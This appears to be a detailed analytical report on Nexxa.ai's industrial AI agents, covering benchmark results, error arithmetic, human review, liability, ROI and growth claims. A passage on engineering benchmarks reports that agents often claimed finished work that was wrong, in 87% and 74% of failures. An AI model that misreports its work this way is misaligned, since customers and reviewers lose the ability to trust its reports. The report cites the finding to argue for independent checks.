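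Plant diagrams (P&IDs) are difficult for a different reason, because one misread line can connect a pump to the wrong tank. According to *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026), early studies found that language models working directly from these diagrams gave inconsistent or physically impossible readings unless constrained. *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)* (Alimin, Schulze Balhorn and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to constrain them, which is to replace the picture with a network of linked records that the model can search. The aim was to reduce invented answers. This works well for a customer with structured files, but one with only paper drawings must first convert them, which again requires reading the diagrams accurately.

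### What specialised tools add

Handoff's result leaves open whether a general model could catch up if given better tools. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 196 tasks using real construction documents. The study ran four general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, first with ordinary tools and then with software that extracts the text, layout and references from drawings. Nomic, the company behind the study, makes that software.

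The extra tools helped most when the difficulty was finding the right page. Average scores rose by 32 points on technical questions about details and by 21 points on finding conflicts between drawings and specifications. The tools helped little on tasks that required following lines on the page. In one task, which was to find notes that pointed to the wrong object, the models scored 100% when the text alone revealed the error and 5% when they had to look at the drawing.

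The models also did badly at reviewing suppliers' submittals. The best score was 23.1 out of 100, partly because the models reported many problems that weren't there. Nexxa's lighting product prepares submittals instead of reviewing them, which is probably easier, but a supplier still has to check that the package meets the specification.

Training can also help. Li and colleagues trained a small, freely available model on 7,000 examples and raised its counting accuracy from 49.3% to 54.3%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. On the hardest floor plans, however, its accuracy rose only from 12% to 14%.

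All three comparisons favour specialised systems, but each was reported by people who had built the tools or the training method. The comparisons also used models older than GPT-6 Astra. If general models keep improving as fast as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, specialised systems will lose some of their advantage. Nexxa can use the better models too, so its accuracy is less at risk than its claim to be more accurate than a general agent.

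### Working in engineering programs

Models have much more trouble operating engineering software. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks from a collection covering 26 professional programs. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6.

Every model did worse when it had to work through the screen, as Nexxa's agents do in programs with no API. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.6 on screen tasks and 47.9 on tasks that allowed typed commands. Claude Opus 5 scored 40.5 and 48.6.

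Nitro is meant to connect programs, so the most important result for Nexxa is on jobs that pass through several of them. Only 6 of 168 attempts at these jobs (3.6%) succeeded. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when the agent moved it to another program. In another, the agent misnamed a column of data, so the next program could not use it. The models also tried a version of four of the design problems that let them choose their own software and skip the handovers. They solved that version in 13 of 28 attempts and the original in none.

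Nexxa's customers have already chosen their software, so its agents can't avoid handovers between programs. But Nexxa's engineers can build and test a connection between two programs once, then reuse it, while the models in the test had to work out each transfer themselves. Typing part numbers into an estimating program is also simpler than designing a machine part. Nexxa's success rate is therefore probably far above 3.6%, though nobody outside the company can say how far.

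*CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with a single human expert on 200 tasks in FreeCAD, a free design program. The agents could use only the screen. The expert completed 87.0% of the tasks, taking about 27 actions on each. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, completed 17.5% and took about 105 actions on each. GPT-5.4 is now an old model, so the gap has probably narrowed.

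Agents also often report that they have finished when the work is wrong. Gao and colleagues found that this happened in 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74% of Claude Opus 5's. One agent, for example, cut a channel into the wrong face of a part. Customers therefore need a check that does not rely on the agent's report.

### How small errors add up

An agent can be right about nearly every symbol and still get most drawings wrong. Suppose a drawing has 200 symbols and an agent reads each one correctly 98% of the time, with each error independent of the others. The average number of errors is:

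200 × 0.02 = 4

The chance of getting the whole drawing right is:

0.98^200 ≈ 0.018, or about 2%

| Accuracy per symbol | Average errors in 200 symbols | Chance that the whole drawing is right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 98% | 4 | 2% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

Real errors are often not independent. If an agent misreads the legend, it may get every symbol of one type wrong. Suppose the drawing has ten types of symbol, with 20 of each, and the agent has a 2% chance of misreading each type throughout. The average is still four errors, but the chance of a perfect drawing rises to 0.98^10, or 82%. The other 18% have at least 20 errors each. These errors are more expensive but easier to find, because an engineer could catch them all by checking one symbol of each type.

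Automatic checks help with independent errors. The software might compare its count with the schedule, the customer's parts list or a second model's reading. Suppose these checks flag three of the four errors and 5% of the correct readings, or about ten false alarms. The engineer then has about 13 flags to review, and if they are all resolved correctly, one error remains on average.

To find that last error, the engineer would have to recheck the whole drawing. The next table is based on the assumptions that a recheck catches 80% of the remaining errors and takes 12 seconds per symbol, that checking each flag takes a minute, and that counting by hand takes an hour and is 99% accurate.

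| Method | Average errors left | Chance that the whole drawing is right | Engineer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 4 | 2% | none |
| Agent and automatic checks; engineer reviews 13 flags | 1 | 37% | 13 minutes |
| The same, then engineer rechecks all 200 symbols | 0.2 | 82% | 53 minutes |
| Engineer counts by hand | 2 | 13% | 60 minutes |

With these numbers, reviewing only the flags saves 47 minutes and leaves fewer errors than counting by hand. A full recheck is more accurate still, but the 200 rechecks take 40 minutes, which cuts the saving to seven. That saving disappears once there are 20 flags, which poor scans could easily produce.

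Buyers should compare the agents with their own staff, not with perfection. They should ask how many errors the checks miss and how many false alarms they raise, because these largely determine how much time an engineer saves. A sensible review would concentrate on expensive items, since the wrong model number for 48 fittings could wipe out the profit on a job, while one missing light switch hardly matters.

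### How well people catch AI errors

The 80% in that calculation may be too generous. People tend to accept a computer's answer when they should question it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this in 27 radiologists, who rated breast scans after seeing advice they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the advice was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

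Reading a breast scan takes more judgement than counting light fittings, so engineers may well do better. But the experiment shows that a qualified person's approval does not prove that they found the errors. If an engineer's recheck caught half of the remaining errors instead of 80%, the chance of a fully correct drawing in the example would fall from 82% to 61%.

Missing items are probably the hardest errors to catch, because a reviewer can see a wrong quantity on the estimate but not an item the agent never found. The estimators in Handoff's test left out about a third of the materials when they did the work themselves, and there is little reason to think they would notice the same omissions in an agent's draft. An engineer could reduce the risk by listing the main items before opening the draft, or by counting one sheet independently and comparing the results.

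Nexxa could also measure how well its customers' engineers check drafts. With the customer's agreement, it could add known errors to some drafts and count how many the engineers find before the drafts go out. It has not published any such measurement.

### Nexxa's statements on autonomy

Human review is the main safeguard Nexxa has described, so it matters whether the company intends to keep it. Its statements have varied:

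| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Agents "act autonomously or collaboratively" |
| August 2025 | "Humans are always in the loop"; an engineer approves every output before it reaches production or customers |
| February 2026 | Companies move from work that people coordinate to work that AI coordinates, and towards "autonomous enterprises" |

The first statement comes from the funding announcement *Nexxa.ai Raises $4.4M to Bring Specialized AI to Heavy Industries*. The second is Wehn's answer when TechIntelPro asked how Nexxa approaches safety in industries where mistakes can kill people. The third is from the company's article that MEXC reposted.

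The two statements from 2025 are compatible if "autonomously" refers to the steps within a task. An agent can read the drawings, look up the parts and fill in an estimate without help, then an engineer can approve the result. Siemens's partner page, which describes Nexxa's agents as executing workflows "autonomously", also fits this reading.

Wehn's claim that the AI doesn't make decisions is harder to accept literally, because choosing a substitute for a light fitting is a decision, even if an engineer can reverse it. Wehn most likely meant that the AI makes no final decisions.

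Wehn's promise that people are "always" in the loop is compatible with the February article only if Wehn meant the product as it was in 2025. A company in which an engineer approves every output is not autonomous in any ordinary sense, and the article links autonomy to high margins, which presumably means using fewer people. The article also promises strict rules and a record of every action, but a record only lets someone find an error afterwards and can't stop it from reaching a customer, as an engineer's approval can.

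In the same August interview, Wehn said Nexxa was working on "artificial superintelligence for heavy industry" and hoped its AI would eventually become the backbone of every very large infrastructure project. The current product still appears to include human approval, as SiliconANGLE described engineers as overseeing the agents in January 2026. A customer that wants to keep the approval step should write it into the contract, because Nexxa's plans suggest that it will rely less on human approval over time.

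### Who answers for a mistake

In Wehn's account, the customer's engineer is responsible for reviewing and approving the work. This largely matches US law on formal engineering documents. Each state licenses professional engineers, who put their seal on documents such as the structural plans for a bridge. An engineer who seals a plan takes responsibility for it and must have prepared it or properly supervised its preparation. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics also bars engineers from signing plans not prepared under their direction and control.

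Software cannot hold a licence, so an engineer cannot pass this duty to an agent or to Nexxa. A quick look at the finished drawing is unlikely to be enough. To judge the result, the engineer needs to understand how the agent reached it, so the logs and rules that Nexxa promises would be useful.

Much of the work Nexxa describes falls outside these rules. Many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so a manufacturer's staff may not need a licence. A materials estimate doesn't normally need a seal either. The company that sends the estimate usually bears the cost of an error. If a supplier offers a fixed price for a job and counts ten light fittings too few, it will probably have to provide the missing ten at its own expense, which would be $1,100 at the earlier example's price of $110 each.

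The supplier might try to recover the money from Nexxa, but its chances would depend on the contract, and Nexxa has not published its standard terms. Software contracts often limit the seller's liability to the fees the customer has paid. On a small first contract, those fees could be much less than the cost of one bad estimate.

### Estimates and live equipment

An engineer can correct a draft estimate before anyone relies on it, but when an agent changes a pump's speed or a railway signal's setting, the change takes effect immediately, and a later review may come too late to prevent an accident.

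Government agencies treat the second kind of work separately. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software, such as the controllers in a factory or power station, that monitors and controls physical equipment.

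The agencies set out four principles for operators:

1. Understand the risks of AI and train staff to deal with them.
2. Use AI only where there is a good reason to, and protect the data it needs.
3. Set rules for who is responsible, and keep testing the system.
4. Keep people in oversight, and make sure the equipment can continue safely if the AI fails.

They also advised against letting language models make safety decisions in these settings. The guidance is not binding, but an operator that ignored it would find that hard to explain after an accident.

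Most of Nexxa's published examples are estimates, quotes and plans, so the guidance does not directly apply to them. It would apply if Nexxa connected its agents to factory or railway controls. The company has not announced a product that does this, and Wehn has promised that anything the agents produce will be approved before it reaches production, which would rule out an agent that acts on its own.

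Some planning work falls between the two. If an agent leaves a brake inspection out of a maintenance schedule, it has only changed a document, but a train may later run with worn brakes. The engineer who approves the schedule may be the last person able to catch the omission, so the customer should also have a fixed program check each schedule against the full list of required inspections and block it if any are missing.

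## Whether the work pays for customers and for Nexxa

*Nexxa.ai Launches Nexxa Nitro*, from September 2025, contains Nexxa's boldest claim about its results, that Fortune 100 customers cut "up to 80%" of the engineering work in estimates and proposals. It doesn't name these customers or give their hours before and after. Siemens is presumably not one of these customers, because it is German and the Fortune 100 ranks US companies.

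As with Octave's "up to" 60%, the average could be far lower. Nexxa also did not say whether the remaining 20% includes the time engineers spend checking the agents' drafts.

### Matikon and the lighting agencies

Matikon makes moving parts for cars, such as air vents, cup holders, storage compartments and charging flaps. It is based in Horb am Neckar, Germany, and has revenue of €200 million, according to *Global partner for kinematic systems in automotive interiors and exteriors*, a page on the website of its owner, Mutares. When a carmaker asks for a price on a new air vent, a supplier like Matikon has to work out the material, moulds and assembly before it can answer.

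Matikon's chief executive, Sascha Dressel, said in Nexxa's September 2025 announcement that inquiries were growing in number and complexity while customers wanted faster answers. Dressel expected Nexxa's technology to speed up this work, improve its quality and "free up valuable capacity", but the project was just starting and he gave no measured result. Nexxa named Matikon again in January 2026, in *Rebuilding America and the World's Industrial Backbone With AI*, but still gave no measured result.

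Matikon supports one part of Nexxa's argument, because its size makes it a much better example of a mid-sized firm than Siemens. But it makes plastic car parts, and Nexxa's pitch centres on railways and infrastructure.

The lighting agencies are further away still, because they are sales businesses. In September 2025, five weeks after opening its early adopter programme to agencies, Nexxa said it was "collaborating with" more than 15 lighting organisations. It has not said how many were paying. Early adopters often get a discount or a free trial in return for helping to shape a product, and *Nexxa.ai Expands Early Adopter Program Following Strong Industry Response* shows that Nexxa was still recruiting them for 2026.

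Nexxa has a larger rival in this market, Parspec, which cited more than 2,400 sales agents at over 100 agencies in a July announcement (Inside Lighting, 2026). Nexxa may have grown since its count of 15, but it has not updated the number.

### What an 80% cut would be worth

Suppose an engineer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on estimates. An 80% cut saves 8 hours, or a fifth of the week. If checking the drafts takes extra time, the saving shrinks:

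| Cut in estimating work | Hours saved | Extra hours of checking | Net saving | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0 | 8 hours | 20% |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 6 hours | 15% |
| 80% | 8 | 4 | 4 hours | 10% |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | 2 hours | 5% |

Even 6 hours would be a lot compared with the time ordinary office AI saves. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reported in August 2026 on a Census Bureau survey in which about 55% of workers used AI on the job. About a third of those users said it saved them one to two hours on their assignments. But most of them were probably using chatbots for writing and research, while Nexxa builds its agents around one time-consuming task.

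If an engineer costs the employer $60 an hour and works 50 weeks a year, saving six hours a week is worth $18,000 a year. *The 90% Problem*, an undated presentation that makes the case for Nexxa, describes the company's contracts as six-figure. If the cheapest is $100,000 a year, a customer would need at least six such engineers to cover the fee from saved time, and a $300,000 contract would require 17. An agency with four estimators would lose money unless Nexxa charged it much less.

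A supplier may also win more jobs if it uses the saved time to price more of them. Matikon, for example, wanted to handle more inquiries. Say a supplier prices 100 jobs a year, wins 10 and makes $30,000 on each. If its engineers use the freed hours to price another 20 and win them at the same rate, it earns an extra $60,000, which could easily be more than the wages saved.

The calculation holds only if there are 20 more jobs worth pricing. A supplier that has been turning down inquiries may have turned down the worst ones, and it would win a smaller share of those. If its competitors buy similar agents, they will all send more estimates for the same number of jobs, so suppliers that buy agents early would gain more than those that buy late.

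In the January 2026 press release, Camila Key Saruhashi of Construct, one of Nexxa's investors, credited the company with "measurable ROI in weeks", meaning a return on the customer's investment. This is a stronger claim than Nexxa's own figures support. Recovering a $100,000 fee in eight weeks would take savings of $12,500 a week. At $60 an hour, about 35 engineers would each have to save 6 hours a week. A very large customer could manage that, but Saruhashi more likely meant that customers start to see savings within weeks, which is much easier to achieve.

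No customer has published such a return. Vivix, a Siemens customer, reported the hours it saved over a full year, though more of the savings came from ordinary applications than from agents. The comparable statistic in Nexxa's profile on the a16z speedrun site is a "100% activation rate on all projects". Nexxa does not define activation, which may only mean that every customer started using the software.

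### The growth claims

Nexxa has published several figures for its growth, and they measure different things.

| Period | Claim | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025, probably | Booked annual contract value tripled in two successive quarters | 9 times the starting value |
| Six months to September 2025 | Revenue grew more than 700% | More than 8 times the starting value |
| Undated | "0 to 980K in 9 months" | Probably $980,000, of an unspecified kind |
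| 2026 | Revenue to grow tenfold | A plan |

Tripling twice multiplies a starting amount by 9 (3 × 3). Growth of 700% multiplies a starting amount by 8, because it adds seven times that amount to the original. The two periods overlap, so multiplying the results together would be wrong.

Annual contract value is what signed contracts are worth per year, and it can be much higher than the revenue a company has earned so far. If a customer signs a one-year, $120,000 contract on 1 December, annual contract value rises by $120,000, but the company earns only $10,000 that month. A customer who cancels a pilot may never pay the rest.

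Nexxa gave no starting amount for either figure. Growth of 700% could mean going from $10 million to $80 million, or from $10,000 to $80,000, which a company might do by signing its second customer.

The $980,000 gives a rough idea of the scale. If it was the annual contract value after the two triplings, Nexxa started from about $109,000 ($980,000 ÷ 9), or about one six-figure contract. A total of $980,000 could also cover at most nine contracts worth $100,000 or more, so Nexxa's 15 lighting organisations could not all have been six-figure customers at that point. This is a guess, because the speedrun profile has no date and it is unclear whether the number is contract value, revenue over nine months or something else, but it is a better guess about size than the percentages permit.

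Nexxa also reported in its September 2025 announcement that revenue rose 90% in August alone. Eightfold growth over six months averages 41% a month. If August was one of the six, the other five averaged about 33%. Growth that uneven is normal for a company with few customers, where one new contract can noticeably raise a month's revenue.

The plan for 2026 assumes slower growth than Nexxa had already claimed. Speedrun's profile advertises "3x every quarter", which would multiply the business by 81 in a year. The plan is for tenfold growth, which takes 78% a quarter and would bring Nexxa from $980,000 to $9.8 million.

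Nobody has reported whether Nexxa is meeting its plan. Wehn told Pulse 2.0 that the company does not disclose revenue, and web and news searches in early December 2026, with a few weeks of the year left, found no outcome for the year. If Nexxa raises a Series A in early 2027, the investors will have seen its accounts, so the size of that round may be the first outside evidence of how the plan went.

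### AI use in manufacturing and construction

Nexxa sells to industries that use less AI than most. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, summarised a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26. About 12% of manufacturers and fewer than 10% of construction and transportation companies used AI in some part of the business, compared with nearly 40% of companies in information and professional services.

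The rates have probably risen since. Across all US businesses, AI use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the Census figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use is higher among larger companies, which are the most likely buyers of a six-figure system. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated recent averages of 40.7% for businesses with at least 250 employees and 33.5% for those with 100 to 249.

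Much of the AI that manufacturers use is outside production. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. It then widened the question to any business function. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that the reported rate of AI use in manufacturing jumped by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, which implies an increase from about 5% to about 12%. This was the largest relative rise among the five industries compared.

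*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% of businesses using AI used it in sales and marketing, while production, sourcing and distribution were among the least common uses. Estimates and proposals are partly sales work, so Nexxa has started close to where companies already accept AI. Its plans for maintenance schedules and core rail systems would take it into areas where few companies have tried AI. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, but they were only around 10% of those asked and may differ from the rest.

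Workers report much higher use than companies do. In the second quarter of 2026, 43.5% of construction workers used generative AI for work (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The two kinds of survey are hard to compare because most businesses are tiny, while most people work for larger ones. Some staff also use chatbots at companies that have not formally adopted AI. An estimator who already pastes specifications into a chatbot may be easier to persuade to use Nexxa, or may see less need for it.

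Manufacturing does better in spending data. Ramp, which provides company credit cards and expense software, tracks what its customers pay AI suppliers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) ranks manufacturing third of seven industries on this measure in September, behind information and finance, with construction sixth. More than half of all businesses in the index paid for AI, about twice the Census rate, probably because Ramp's customers are keener on new software than the average company.

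Low use could mean that Nexxa has a large market left to win, or that its market doesn't want the product. The Census survey somewhat supports the second reading, since the most common reason companies gave for not planning to use AI was that it did not apply to their business. Some are surely right, such as a small roofing firm that prices jobs by looking at the roof. Others may know AI only as a chatbot. Nexxa can change their minds by visiting to show them an agent at work, but it has to pay for each visit.

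### Productivity before and after adoption

Few companies have seen AI raise their productivity so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 69% of the companies used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

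The survey shows that buying AI has rarely been enough to change a company's results. But it covers all industries and all kinds of AI, and the executives surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so it doesn't show that an agent built for one costly task would fail.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests why. In Census Bureau data on US manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, companies that adopted AI in production became less productive and less profitable at first. Those that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster. Economists call this dip followed by a rise a J-curve.

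The early losses fell mainly on older businesses. About a third of the loss at older factories came from abandoning structured ways of managing production. A factory that installs a machine vision system and stops its regular quality meetings may lose more from ending the meetings than it gains from the system. Nexxa's target customers are older companies with settled routines.

The study has important limits as a guide to Nexxa. Its later gains are only for companies that survived, which leaves out any that adopted AI and went out of business, and its data end in 2021, before AI agents like Nexxa's existed. An agent that drafts estimates disrupts a factory much less than a new system on the production line, so the dip should be shallower and shorter.

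A small early drop in productivity can still delay the return by a year. Suppose a customer with ten engineers pays Nexxa $150,000 a year. For the first 12 weeks, the engineers test the agents by preparing many estimates both with and without them, and each engineer loses 2 hours a week. For the other 38 weeks, each saves 6 hours a week.

| | Hours saved | Value at $60 an hour | Nexxa's fee | Result |
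|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2,280 − 240 = 2,040 | $122,400 | $150,000 | −$27,600 |
| Year 2 | 3,000 | $180,000 | $150,000 | +$30,000 |

The customer breaks even only at the end of the second year. A customer that believed the promise of a return in weeks might well judge the project after three months and cancel it.

The J-curve is also an argument for Nexxa's way of working. Most US businesses that use AI have made no operational changes to support it, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same Census survey. If companies gain from AI only after they reorganise the work around it, the lack of changes could explain why so few executives see a benefit. Nexxa's engineers are there to do that reorganising. Companies that use AI more broadly also tend to perform better commercially, according to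 *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, though successful companies can better afford to experiment.

### Custom installation as a software business

Sending engineers to customers helps the customers but costs Nexxa money. A conventional software company can write a program once and sell it many times, so each extra sale costs little, while a consultancy has to hire more people to do more work. Nexxa's value to its investors depends on which kind of company it comes to resemble.

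The usual measure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Assume a contract worth $300,000 a year, an engineer who costs Nexxa $250,000 and $30,000 for running the models:

| Engineer's time spent on this customer | Labour | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole year | $250,000 | $20,000 | 7% |
| Half the year | $125,000 | $145,000 | 48% |
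| A tenth of the year | $25,000 | $245,000 | 82% |

The first row shows the economics of a poor consultancy, and the last shows those of a good software company. A customer could move from the first row to the last within two years if the installation went well and needed little attention afterwards.

Palantir is the best evidence that this can happen on a large scale. It became known for sending its own engineers to customers, and for years critics dismissed it as a consultancy. In the filings for its 2020 stock market listing, it reported a loss of about $580 million for 2019 on revenue of $743 million. Its gross margin rose from 67% in 2019 to 80% in 2024, as it reused more of its software and spent less on each installation.

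Palantir's history is less encouraging about the time and money involved. Founded in 2003, it made its first annual profit in 2023. Its investors could cover two decades of losses, while Nexxa has raised $14 million.

Contract size may be the bigger difference. Palantir's average customer paid it $5.6 million in 2019. Five engineers at $250,000 each would cost 22% of that, while just one would cost 83% of a $300,000 contract. Nexxa therefore has to standardise its installations much sooner than Palantir did, and for customers whose old programs have less in common.

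*The 90% Problem* answers that AI coding tools have made custom work much cheaper. If these tools let an engineer install four systems a year instead of one, the labour cost per system falls to $62,500 and the first-year margin on a $300,000 contract rises to 69%.

Coding tools have improved enough to make this plausible for the programming. They help less with the rest of the job, such as getting access to a customer's data, learning how its estimators choose a substitute part, and persuading the estimators to trust the agents. The tools are also available to everyone, so Nexxa's competitors can cut their prices and some customers can build agents themselves.

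Custom connections need upkeep as well. If 30 customers each have five connected programs, and each program changes once a year, Nexxa will have 150 changes to test every year. Shared components reduce this work only where customers run the same programs, but Nexxa looks for customers with unusual programs.

Nexxa could improve its margins by charging for results, as Arrakis does for about half of its fees. Nexxa could then earn far more from an agent that saves a customer $500,000 than it spent on the labor. But it would bear part of the loss whenever a project failed, which is a serious risk for a company with so few large contracts.

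### What $9 million buys

Most of a company like Nexxa's spending goes on people. At an assumed $250,000 per employee per year, including salary, benefits, travel and a share of the office:

$9,000,000 ÷ $250,000 = 36 person-years

Built In Montreal, a job site, lists 30 employees at Nexxa, slightly more than the 26 on Rocketlist. If Nexxa had employed 30 people from the start, the $9 million would last just over 14 months, until about the end of March 2027. That is also the end of the quarter in which Nexxa hopes to raise its Series A. The company probably has longer, because it started with fewer employees and also had leftover pre-seed money, income from customers and computing credits from speedrun.

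If Nexxa increased its revenue tenfold as planned, from $980,000 to $9.8 million a year, it could pay for 39 employees at the same rate, enough to cover its present staff without new investors. If revenue only tripled, it could pay for 12.

Nexxa would need about 33 contracts of $300,000 to reach $9.8 million in revenue, roughly 30 more than it would need for $980,000. If half of the 36 person-years go to installations and the rest to building the platform, selling and management, Nexxa has 18 person-years for those 30 customers, or about seven months of one engineer's time for each. An engineer who installs a system in a few weeks, as Nexxa promises, would have plenty of time left to look after it. If the typical customer needs someone on site for a year, the seed money covers 18 installations, and revenue would reach only about $6 million.
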